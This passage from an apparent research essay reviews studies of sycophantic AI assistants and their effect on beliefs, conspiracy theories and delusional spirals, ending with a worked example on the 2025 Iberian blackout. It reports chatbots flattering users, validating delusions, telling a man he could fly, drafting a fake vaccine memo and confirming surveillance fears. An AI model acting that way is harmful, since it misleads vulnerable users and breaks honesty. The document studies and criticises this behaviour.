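*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and a challenging one that offered counterarguments. The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, many of which involved a questionable decision. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the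 neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, talking with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than talking with the neutral one did.

These results suggest that disagreement lowers conviction more reliably than agreement raises it. However, Rathje and colleagues did find an effect of agreement when they compared it with a chat about pets.

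The three-week study also partially tests the delusional spiral. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session. But participants picked from a list of 16 topics, and the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. A user who returns every night to the same theory, with an assistant that remembers the last conversation, might respond differently.

### When nobody tells the assistant to agree

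Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested an assistant like the ones people ordinarily use. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much tax a person owes or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before making some of the decisions, and made the others alone.

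The assistant was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. But participants who leaned towards giving a lot and those who leaned towards giving little ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the 30 decisions. The gap would have widened if the assistant had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a prediction, 82 per cent had expected it to widen.

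The most likely reason is that the assistant told people things they did not know. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also argue that people expect an assistant to agree with them and adjust for it. Someone who expects agreement has reason to reconsider when more than a third of the points in a reply go against their view.

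This helps explain why the result differs from Chandra's simulations. In those, when a user kept suggesting a false plot, a truthful sycophant supplied evidence for it 64 per cent of the time. That is close to the 62 per cent here, though the two figures count different things. A naive user takes 64 per cent support at face value and becomes convinced, but a user who expected 80 per cent would learn that the case was weaker than they had thought.

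People only partly adjusted for the assistant's flattery. When the researchers told the assistant to help participants feel confident in their leaning, the two sides converged less, though they did not move significantly further apart than people who had decided alone. People who used AI less than weekly also converged less, perhaps because they did not expect the flattery.

Default assistants had different effects across experiments. GPT-5.1 made people surer of a wrong rule, GPT-4o had no significant effect on the extremity of opinions about gun control, and the assistants in the decision tasks drew people away from their first leaning. Differences in what other information people had may explain much of this. In the number game, people saw only examples the assistant had picked. In the decision tasks, they had a full description of the problem, and the assistant usually mentioned something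 on the other side. People in the decision tasks had also formed their leanings just a minute earlier, while many people have held their opinions on gun control for years.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked 200 people to discuss policies such as a four-day working week with GPT-5.4-mini. They told the model to put accuracy before agreement, to agree gently or to agree strongly, or left it at its default. People changed their opinion rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, and the instruction made no significant difference. Their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6 per cent with the default one. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects on opinion.

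*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an even smaller study with 83 participants, found that 59 per cent of people shifted their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 31 per cent after a balanced one and 33 per cent after one that reinforced their view.

### From opinions to conspiracy theories

None of these experiments was about a conspiracy theory, and there seems to be no published trial in which an assistant simply agreed with people who believed one. The promotion experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest, but those assistants had instructions to keep arguing for the theory, and the participants were undecided. If a participant objected that a plot involving thousands of people would have leaked, a promoting assistant would try to answer the objection, while a sycophantic one might agree with it.

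One-sided facts moved political opinions, confirming examples made people surer of a wrong rule, and mostly accurate claims raised belief in conspiracy theories. Favourable facts would probably still change minds if an assistant offered them out of agreement rather than on instruction.

It is harder to predict how much agreeable assistants would raise belief in conspiracy theories. Agreement might mainly protect committed believers from doubt, which a before-and-after rating would not show. The available evidence also differs between topics. Both sides of the gun debate can cite plenty of accurate statistics, but an assistant arguing that the moon landing was faked would soon have to invent evidence or rely on misleading details.

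Models may also be less willing to agree about facts than about opinions. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default model sided with the user's stated view on 72 to 80 per cent of questions about philosophy, politics and language research, where an even-handed model would do so about half the time. On factual questions, it still gave the correct answer 60 per cent of the time after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one, compared with 9 per cent for the same model with strong instructions to agree. This is consistent with the 2024 audit by FitzGerald and colleagues, in which chatbots usually countered conspiracy theories.

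The decision experiment may be a better guide to how people with a new and vague suspicion would respond. Someone who has just heard that police are hiding something about a shooting may know little about the case, so even an agreeable assistant could tell them something that changes their mind. A person who has spent ten years reading about the Kennedy assassination already knows the usual facts and has answers to many of them.

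### Why users' preferences are a problem for companies

An assistant that pleasantly misleads people may do better commercially than one that corrects them. In Rathje's experiments, people consistently preferred and chose agreeable assistants over challenging ones. Participants in Cheng's experiments said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return to the sycophantic model. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those people mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

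Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant on a million users each. One version points out that a user's theory about an election depends on a misread spreadsheet, and the other calls the theory intriguing. The second version gets better ratings and more return visits. Its users are also now more often wrong, but those figures don't measure that. If the users resemble Rathje's participants, they won't complain about bias either. A company that chose the first version would be giving up ratings and return visits for an improvement in its users' accuracy that it usually can't measure.

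Companies do not necessarily gain by making assistants ever more agreeable. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first assistant lower for respect than the strongly agreeable one (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47), and lower for trust than the default. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default. In the decision experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable. Companies may already be near the level of agreement that users like best, and the commercial risk lies in becoming noticeably less agreeable than a competitor.

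A company might avoid the conflict by keeping the warmth and balancing the facts, since in Rathje's third experiment validation made conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts changed attitudes. But training may make it hard to separate warmth from how a model handles facts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked models the same questions with and without a mistaken belief from the user, before and after training them to sound warmer. According to the press report *Friendly AI Chatbots More Likely to Support Conspiracy Theories, Study Finds*, the five warmer models made 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes and were 40 per cent more likely to support conspiracy theories. The study tested the models' replies and did not measure what users came to believe.

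Removing a chatbot's flattery but not its agreement could make matters worse, because the flattery puts users on their guard. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment on opinions about self-driving cars. People became sceptical of a chatbot that both adopted their views and praised them, but many found it more authentic when it adopted their views without the praise.

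People who believe conspiracy theories may be more open to balanced answers than these preferences suggest. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* describes a study of a news chatbot that presented several viewpoints. The 23 participants with strong conspiracy beliefs about climate change trusted the chatbot more, and were keener to use it, than the 35 with weak conspiracy beliefs. They may have liked it because it gave their view a hearing alongside the others, which a debunking assistant would not do.

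## Evidence from assistants in public use

Assistants in public use, unlike those in the experiments, have not been told which side to take, and companies can change an assistant's training and system prompt without announcing it. Evidence on how these assistants respond to a user's suspicions comes from audits of their replies, records of real conversations and reports about individual users.

### Two audits with opposite headlines

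In August 2026, NPR reported in a headline that chatbots had done "surprisingly well" against foreign propaganda, while Full Fact described them in its headline as "spouting misinformation". NPR ran its test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources.

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 false stories spread by China, Iran, Russia or their allies | Online claims that Full Fact was about to check |
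| Questions | One neutral and one leading question per story | One neutral question per claim |
| Products | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access | ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, through the companies' developer channels |
| Timing | Mid-July 2026 | From February 2026, before and after each fact-check |
| Result | About three-quarters of replies debunked the story | 39 major errors in five months |

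One of NPR's leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected the mistake. Huo explains that NPR counted a reply as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard when it wrote that a French magazine had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such report. The reply did not mention until its sixth paragraph that there seemed to be no official confirmation, so a user who stopped reading earlier would have missed it.

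The two results could reflect the same rate of error. Full Fact reported 39 errors but not how many questions it had asked, so the errors could be a small or a large share of the total. NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and got 180 replies. If a quarter of those fell short, there were about 45 failures, and a list of them would have looked as alarming as Full Fact's.

Full Fact probably also asked harder questions. Of the 33 errors it found before publishing its articles, 27 concerned an image or a video, such as an AI-generated picture of an aeroplane window. To answer such questions correctly, a model has to recognise a fake or find out where a picture came from, whereas NPR asked about events that a chatbot could look up. Full Fact asked its questions before its own fact-check existed. After publication, every model that had been wrong about the window corrected itself. Other errors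 remained, including two Gemini models' claim that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real.

Timing matters for conspiracy theories too. Huo cites a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those conditions are present in the first hours after a shooting, so the same assistant might give a worse answer then than a month later.

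OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own software, rather than the products the public sees. Google added that the models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. Full Fact had already published its articles by then, so the retest cannot show how the website would have answered before publication.

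Few of the claims in either audit were conspiracy theories. A person could believe that Ukraine hit its own monastery, or that a fire in Glasgow was a missile strike on Tel Aviv, without believing in a secret plot. The audits do show how often an assistant accepts a false premise about recent news, and suspicion often starts from such a premise.

### What an audit counts as failure

Some audits count a refusal to answer as a failure. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of false claims that favour China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, so the two percentages do not show how often each group repeated the false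 claims.

Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots spread false information twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Over that year, companies had let their chatbots search the web and decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also gave them more chances to repeat something false. The 2025 rate and NPR's come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether assistants have improved since.

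Someone with a suspicion who doesn't ask an assistant will often use a search engine. NPR compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search results did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the story most of the time. Someone who searches and reads only the summary may therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks a chatbot.

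### Answers that leave a theory open

The audit by FitzGerald and colleagues in late 2024 is more directly relevant, because it covered nine conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote their questions as a "casually curious" person might after hearing something in the news. They followed a method that Glazunova and colleagues developed in 2023 to check whether social media companies were enforcing bans on Russian state media.

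Coders checked each reply for ten features, and one reply could have several. For example, a reply could counter a theory with facts and still encourage the user to look into it further. When asked about the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, Grok mentioned that it had debunked the theory and then listed websites that promote it. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that a curious user might not have found those sites so easily alone.

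One of the features was "bothsidesing", in which a reply presents a conspiratorial explanation and the official account as if they were equally credible. Grok's "Fun Mode", since withdrawn as a menu option, did this most. Asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it replied that "where there's smoke, there could be fire", or that someone might just be burning toast. A user who already had a vague suspicion would still have it after reading this, and might also think that nobody knows the answer.

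All the chatbots gave such replies to questions about the Kennedy assassination. One ChatGPT model mentioned the theory of CIA involvement before naming Lee Harvey Oswald, and only later added that there was no concrete evidence for the theory. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that some questions about the assassination remain open, but they worry that a theory people treat as a harmless curiosity can lead them to believe other theories. The promotion experiments give this concern some support, since arguing for one theory slightly raised belief in theories that nobody had discussed.

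The audit codes even-handed replies about both the Kennedy assassination and chemtrails as a problem, but presenting both sides is sometimes reasonable. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy, although scientists later rejected the sound recording it had relied on. An accurate answer about Kennedy could mention this. There is no comparable finding for chemtrails, so a reply that gave both sides equal weight would misrepresent the evidence.

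The chatbots pushed back most firmly against theories with a racist element, such as the Great Replacement, and long-standing political ones, such as those about Barack Obama's birth certificate. They countered less consistently the newer claims that Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged the election. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies had built safeguards topic by topic, which would leave new theories uncovered. But they could not see how the companies trained the models, and a simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the training data contained far more rebuttals of the older theories.

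A follow-up audit tested whether the safeguards work outside English. In *Do generative AI chatbots keep us safe from conspiracy theories?*, FitzGerald describes putting 15 questions to ChatGPT, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek in nine languages. In languages with little training data, such as Irish, the chatbots more often encouraged users to engage with conspiracy theories. These findings are initial and lack published rates, but they suggest that English-language audits overstate how safe assistants are for many users.

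### Conversations of twenty turns

These audits all graded replies to single questions. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested longer conversations (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). They used 14 opening messages, some about vaccines, UFOs or control of the weather, others about personal delusions or home-made scientific theories. The language model Kimi K2 then played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants graded each reply from ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5 for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true.

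In one conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials. It then suggested adding a fake company denial and praised the user for "turning quiet suspicion into structured scrutiny". It was helping with a project that the user seemed to enjoy, and nobody had instructed it to promote a conspiracy theory.

On the ordinary ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-5 scored about a third as high as ChatGPT-4o for harmful behaviour, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the graders counted open praise as sycophancy and recorded the reinforcement of delusions separately. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, praise made conversations pleasant but did not make people's views more extreme.

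The two models also differed in when they suggested getting help, though their averages over the whole conversation were almost the same. ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and then less and less. ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often, peaking near the end, which is more useful to someone whose beliefs are becoming stranger as the conversation goes on.

Kirgis and colleagues ran every conversation through both the website and the developer channel. ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the developer channel, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better there. OpenAI and Google therefore had a fair point about Full Fact's method, but their public products would not necessarily have made fewer errors.

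Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, an earlier test of ChatGPT-5 through the developer channel found roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, with the same 14 openings and product name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. OpenAI has released several models since, so this study's figures describe autumn 2025, not the assistants people use now. NPR's test is more recent, but it did not cover long conversations.

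The study included only 14 conversations for each combination of model and channel, and the two human graders often disagreed (their scores for individual behaviours correlated at .41). The simulated user was also more persistent than many people would be. On the other hand, the researchers turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and that memory might have made it more likely to go along with a user's beliefs.

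### A week of conversations with Claude

An audit shows how an assistant replies to a given question, but not how often people ask it. The companies that run assistants hold the records that could show this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

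To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest for several risks, including "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation counted as severe if Claude supplied made-up information or confirmed a delusional belief, for example by agreeing with the user about a government plot. It counted as moderate if Claude validated a questionable belief or left a misperception unchallenged.

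Severe cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

The figure could be wrong in either direction. On a test set, the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. But there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe cases. A headline rate that depends on the line between moderate and severe requires closer agreement.

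The figure also doesn't measure agreement with conspiracy theories. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, such as whether an ex-partner was still in love. Claude rarely invented claims outright. It usually validated what the user already believed, or gave a precise answer to something nobody could know.

Some of the severe conversations did involve belief in plots. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users who thought relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them cited technical glitches and coincidences as evidence. Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' accounts grew more elaborate. This resembles the loop in the mathematical model of a delusional spiral. The records can't show whether the same users would have become just as convinced without Claude.

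In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who come to believe something false will not say so in the same conversation.

Dividing by all conversations makes the risk look small because many of them rarely involve it. About 40 per cent were about software development. If, to use an invented figure, only one conversation in 100 contained a suspicion or delusion that Claude could confirm, and all the severe cases were among them, the rate for those conversations would be 7.6 per cent. The rating scheme put accurate corrections in the same category as ordinary accurate answers, so it did not count how often Claude corrected a user's false suspicion. A comparison with NPR's three-quarters would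 need that number.

### Ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. They found that interactions with moderate or severe reality distortion potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up, as were those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when people had followed Claude's advice and regretted it, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice a harm, and it is hard for people to notice that their own beliefs are false.

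People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. But the pattern matches the experiments in which participants preferred agreeable assistants, and these users were not taking part in a study.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise almost anything users wrote, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later added that a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Tests before release, including a trial with some users, had looked good. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update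 anyway.

Anthropic's researchers checked whether their own training had a similar fault. They generated several replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the program that scores replies in training to select the best. Selecting from more replies made little difference to the share of chosen replies that validated false beliefs or otherwise undermined the user's judgement. Users favoured such replies, but the program's scores neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

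Among the rated interactions, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

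The two best-known cases of delusional spirals date from May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so that version of GPT-4o cannot explain them. Kashmir Hill reported both for the New York Times, the second with Dylan Freedman.

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. According to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), The Star's reprint of Hill's article, he then began discussing with it the idea that we live in a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world had not been made for him: "It was built to contain you. But it failed. You're waking up" (quoted in Longreads, 2025).

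ChatGPT also told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* adds that it suggested he leave his friends and family and change his medication. When he asked whether he could fly if he jumped from a 19-storey building and fully believed he could, ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT further questions.

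Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that his conversation with a chatbot lasted 300 hours over 21 days. That is more than 2,000 times as long as the average debunking conversation in the 2024 experiments.

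Briefly's *With AI chatbots, Big Tech is moving fast and breaking people* notes that he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his ideas were real, so he was not simply credulous, but it reassured him each time. According to Longreads (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the New York Times that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and changing course. By that point, most of the text that the model is continuing is written as if the discovery were real.

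Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing his ideas, according to Fortune (2025). This does not show that Gemini was the better model, because it had not been part of the previous million words of conversation, and a new conversation with ChatGPT might also have given him a different answer. Either way, asking the same assistant in the same conversation was a poor check on his ideas.

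### Delusions and shared theories

Psychiatrists generally use "delusion" for a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and that others in their community do not share. People usually learn conspiracy theories from others, and many believe the same ones. Someone who thinks the CIA killed Kennedy can find books that argue for it and friends who agree, and probably goes about daily life as before. Someone who is sure the CIA has bugged their kettle is usually alone in that belief and may be ill.

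Brooks's formula was not a conspiracy theory, since it involved no secret group. Torres started from an idea that many people discuss for fun, but his role as a Breaker concerned only him. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brooks, who later joined a support group for people with similar experiences, describes three kinds of delusion among its members. Some concern mathematics and logic, and some are spiritual. Only the third kind, persecutory delusions in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict, comes close to a conspiracy theory.

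Conspiracy beliefs and delusions can overlap. The claim that intelligence agencies secretly watch citizens is about public life and is sometimes true. It becomes more like a delusion when a person decides that every passing van is part of an operation against them. An assistant that keeps confirming the general claim could make the personal one seem more plausible, but nobody has tested this.

Because of this difference, the debunking experiments do not show that eight minutes of counterevidence would have helped Torres, and his case is weak evidence of how ChatGPT affects the views of someone who asks about Kennedy once. Such cases are popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, and Hudon and Stip (2025) use the term only as a descriptive label.

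### Counting cases

The Human Line Project, a Canadian group that supports people harmed by chatbots, keeps the best-known count of such cases. Founded in March 2025, it had documented more than 240 that year and had helped 357 people by 2026, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site. According to a March 2026 *Guardian* article quoted by Irish Tech News, the stories the group collected came from 22 countries and included 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests.

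These numbers do not give a rate. According to The Logic, the group's staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and send questionnaires to the people involved or their relatives. They will miss people who never post about what happened or don't realise anything is wrong. They have no reason to record the far larger number who discussed strange ideas with a chatbot and came to no harm. More publicity would also bring in more cases, even if the problem were not growing.

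The count also cannot show that chatbots caused the harm. Suppose that one person in 5,000 develops a psychotic illness for the first time each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so some 160,000 of them would fall ill within a year even if it had no effect. Many would have talked to it about their delusions, and their chat records might look much like those of people it had made ill. This rate is only illustrative, but any realistic one would produce far more than 357 such coincidental cases.

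Torres and Brooks reportedly had no relevant history of mental illness. This makes coincidence less likely but does not rule it out, since many people who develop a psychotic illness have no earlier diagnosis. Their transcripts are better evidence about the assistant than about the illness. They show that a publicly available product told a man he could fly and said 50 times that an imaginary discovery was real. Seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in California in November 2025 allege that ChatGPT caused their delusions, but filing a lawsuit does not establish that it did.

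Researchers who study the chat records in detail often depend on the same sources. The Human Line Project referred 12 of the 19 people in a Stanford study of conversations that had gone wrong. Because everyone in the study was already in a spiral, it can show how a spiral develops once it has begun, but not how many similar conversations ended without one.

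## How an assistant should answer someone who wants a single cause

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Trains and traffic lights stopped, and some people, including some local politicians, suspected a cyber-attack. Suppose someone who still suspects one asks an assistant, "It was sabotage that caused the April 2025 Iberian blackout, wasn't it?" The official investigation found several causes, none of them sabotage. The assistant could reply in at least five ways.

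| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Agree | "You're right to be suspicious. That much power doesn't vanish in five seconds by accident." |
| Decline | "I can't discuss that. Please consult official sources." |
| List all views as equal | "Some people blame sabotage, others solar power or the grid operator. You'll have to decide for yourself." |
| Rebut with evidence | "No. Investigators looked for signs of an attack and found none." |
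| Set out the several causes | "The voltage rose out of control, for several reasons, and power stations disconnected one after another." |

### Comparing the five replies

Users would probably enjoy agreement most. In several experiments, people preferred agreeable assistants and wanted to use them again. Agreement is accurate when the user is right, but those assistants agreed with everyone. When they supplied facts, people's political views ended up more extreme than after talking to an assistant that challenged them. A mildly agreeable assistant may do less damage. In the decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people still learned from the opposing points it raised.

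Declining to answer at least avoids spreading a falsehood, but it leaves the user with a suspicion and no other explanation. In the experiment on two air disasters, people with a strong need for closure seemed to accept a plot as the explanation under just those conditions. The user may also try a search engine next, and NPR found that search results left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did.

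Giving every view equal space suits a question that the evidence leaves open, such as where the coronavirus came from. It may also appeal to people who dislike being lectured. In the small news-chatbot study that PsyPost described, participants with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted balanced answers more than other participants did. But equal space would be misleading for the blackout, because investigators searched for sabotage and did not find it. It would also give someone who hates uncertainty little reason to abandon the explanation they already had.

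Rebuttal has the best evidence, since it lowered belief in conspiracy theories across a series of randomised trials. But a correction that offers no alternative explanation can leave a gap in the user's account, as it did in the warehouse-fire experiments, and the user might fill the gap with another single cause.

Some people also distrust the evidence. Wardle and colleagues quote a participant in the 2024 debunking experiments who was "not as quick to trust official government sources". A rebuttal for such a person should describe what investigators did, because citing their official titles will not help.

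Explaining the several causes is the most accurate reply and fills the gap, but there is only indirect evidence that it would persuade anyone. The fire experiments replaced one cause with another, and the debunking trials measured belief in a plot. Neither tested how people respond to three or four causes at once. A few technical faults may also seem too small to explain the loss of power in two countries. After Charlie Kirk's death, Costello and colleagues found that a static list of facts lowered belief less than a conversation about the person's own suspicion. An assistant will therefore probably do best if it answers the suspicion first and then explains what happened instead.

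### What caused the blackout

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the official investigation's final report on 20 March 2026. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators wrote it, led by specialists from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, whose networks the blackout did not affect.

In this blackout, the first of its kind in Europe, the voltage was too high. Voltage is roughly the pressure that pushes electricity through the wires. Too much can damage equipment, so power stations disconnect automatically when it passes a set level. To hold voltage down, power stations and other equipment absorb "reactive power", energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work.

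Spain's voltage control was weak before anything went wrong that day. According to ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage changed. Conventional plants were supposed to respond, but some did not meet the requirements and faced no financial consequence. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines (Portugal allowed 420), leaving little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect.

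La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025), which covers an earlier inquiry by the Spanish government, reports that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, scheduled ten thermal power stations to help control voltage on 28 April. One of them reported at 20:00 on the 27th that it would not be available. Red Eléctrica rearranged the schedule but did not replace that station for the middle of the day.

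Power on the grid swung back and forth at 12:03 and again at 12:19. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with their standard measures, but these reduced the flow on some lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Red Eléctrica had also disconnected some of its shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, when the voltage was briefly low during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand.

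At 12:32:57, plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. Many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid, and the Spanish inquiry concluded that some had disconnected when they should not have. Emergency systems cut off customers, which helps when power is short but could not stop the voltage from rising. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

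The panel concluded that there was no single root cause. Its briefing sets out how the factors led to one another but does not give each one a share of the responsibility. An assistant that called one of them "the main cause" would therefore be adding its own judgement, but it can still list the causes in the order they occurred.

### Other single causes on offer

Someone who gives up the idea of sabotage can easily find another single cause. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) describes how parts of the British press blamed renewable energy for the blackout almost at once. The *Daily Telegraph* ran the front-page headline "Net-zero blamed for blackout chaos" above an article that concluded several factors were probably involved. Like the unguarded roof at Butler, renewable energy is part of the explanation. Wind and solar plants that could not respond to voltage contributed, but so did conventional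 plants that were supposed to respond and did not do so effectively.

The companies involved offer their own explanations. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the association of large Spanish power companies blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning turbines. Red Eléctrica (2026) replies that the blackout had many causes and that the company "did not fail". It also draws attention to one plant that people in the industry were discussing as the origin within hours of the blackout.

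Both sides have money at stake, because in April 2026 the Spanish energy regulator, CNMC, opened cases that could lead to fines for a number of companies. CNMC (2026) warned that these cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, and that some concern practices on other days. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. According to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026), the first fines, for minor infringements, were almost ready in early December 2026. A user who sees a headline about these fines could easily conclude that investigators have found the culprit.

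### What sabotage would have left behind

An attacker who broke into the grid's computers would probably have left traces, such as unauthorised access or commands that no operator gave. Several Spanish agencies looked for them. El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* lists what they did:

- The military's cyber command visited five control centres for power stations.
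- The government's cybersecurity coordination office made twelve visits to control centres.
- The national cybersecurity institute sent the court eight reports on the centres it had audited.
- Police intelligence officers went through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica.

None of them found signs of an attack, and nobody in the recordings or emails mentioned one. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, had also said in October 2025 that nothing in the European investigation pointed to a cyber-attack (Insurance Journal, 2025).

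Physical sabotage would probably have left damaged equipment. Carbon Brief reports that more than 99 per cent of the electricity supply was back by the next morning, which would have been difficult if someone had destroyed important parts of the grid.

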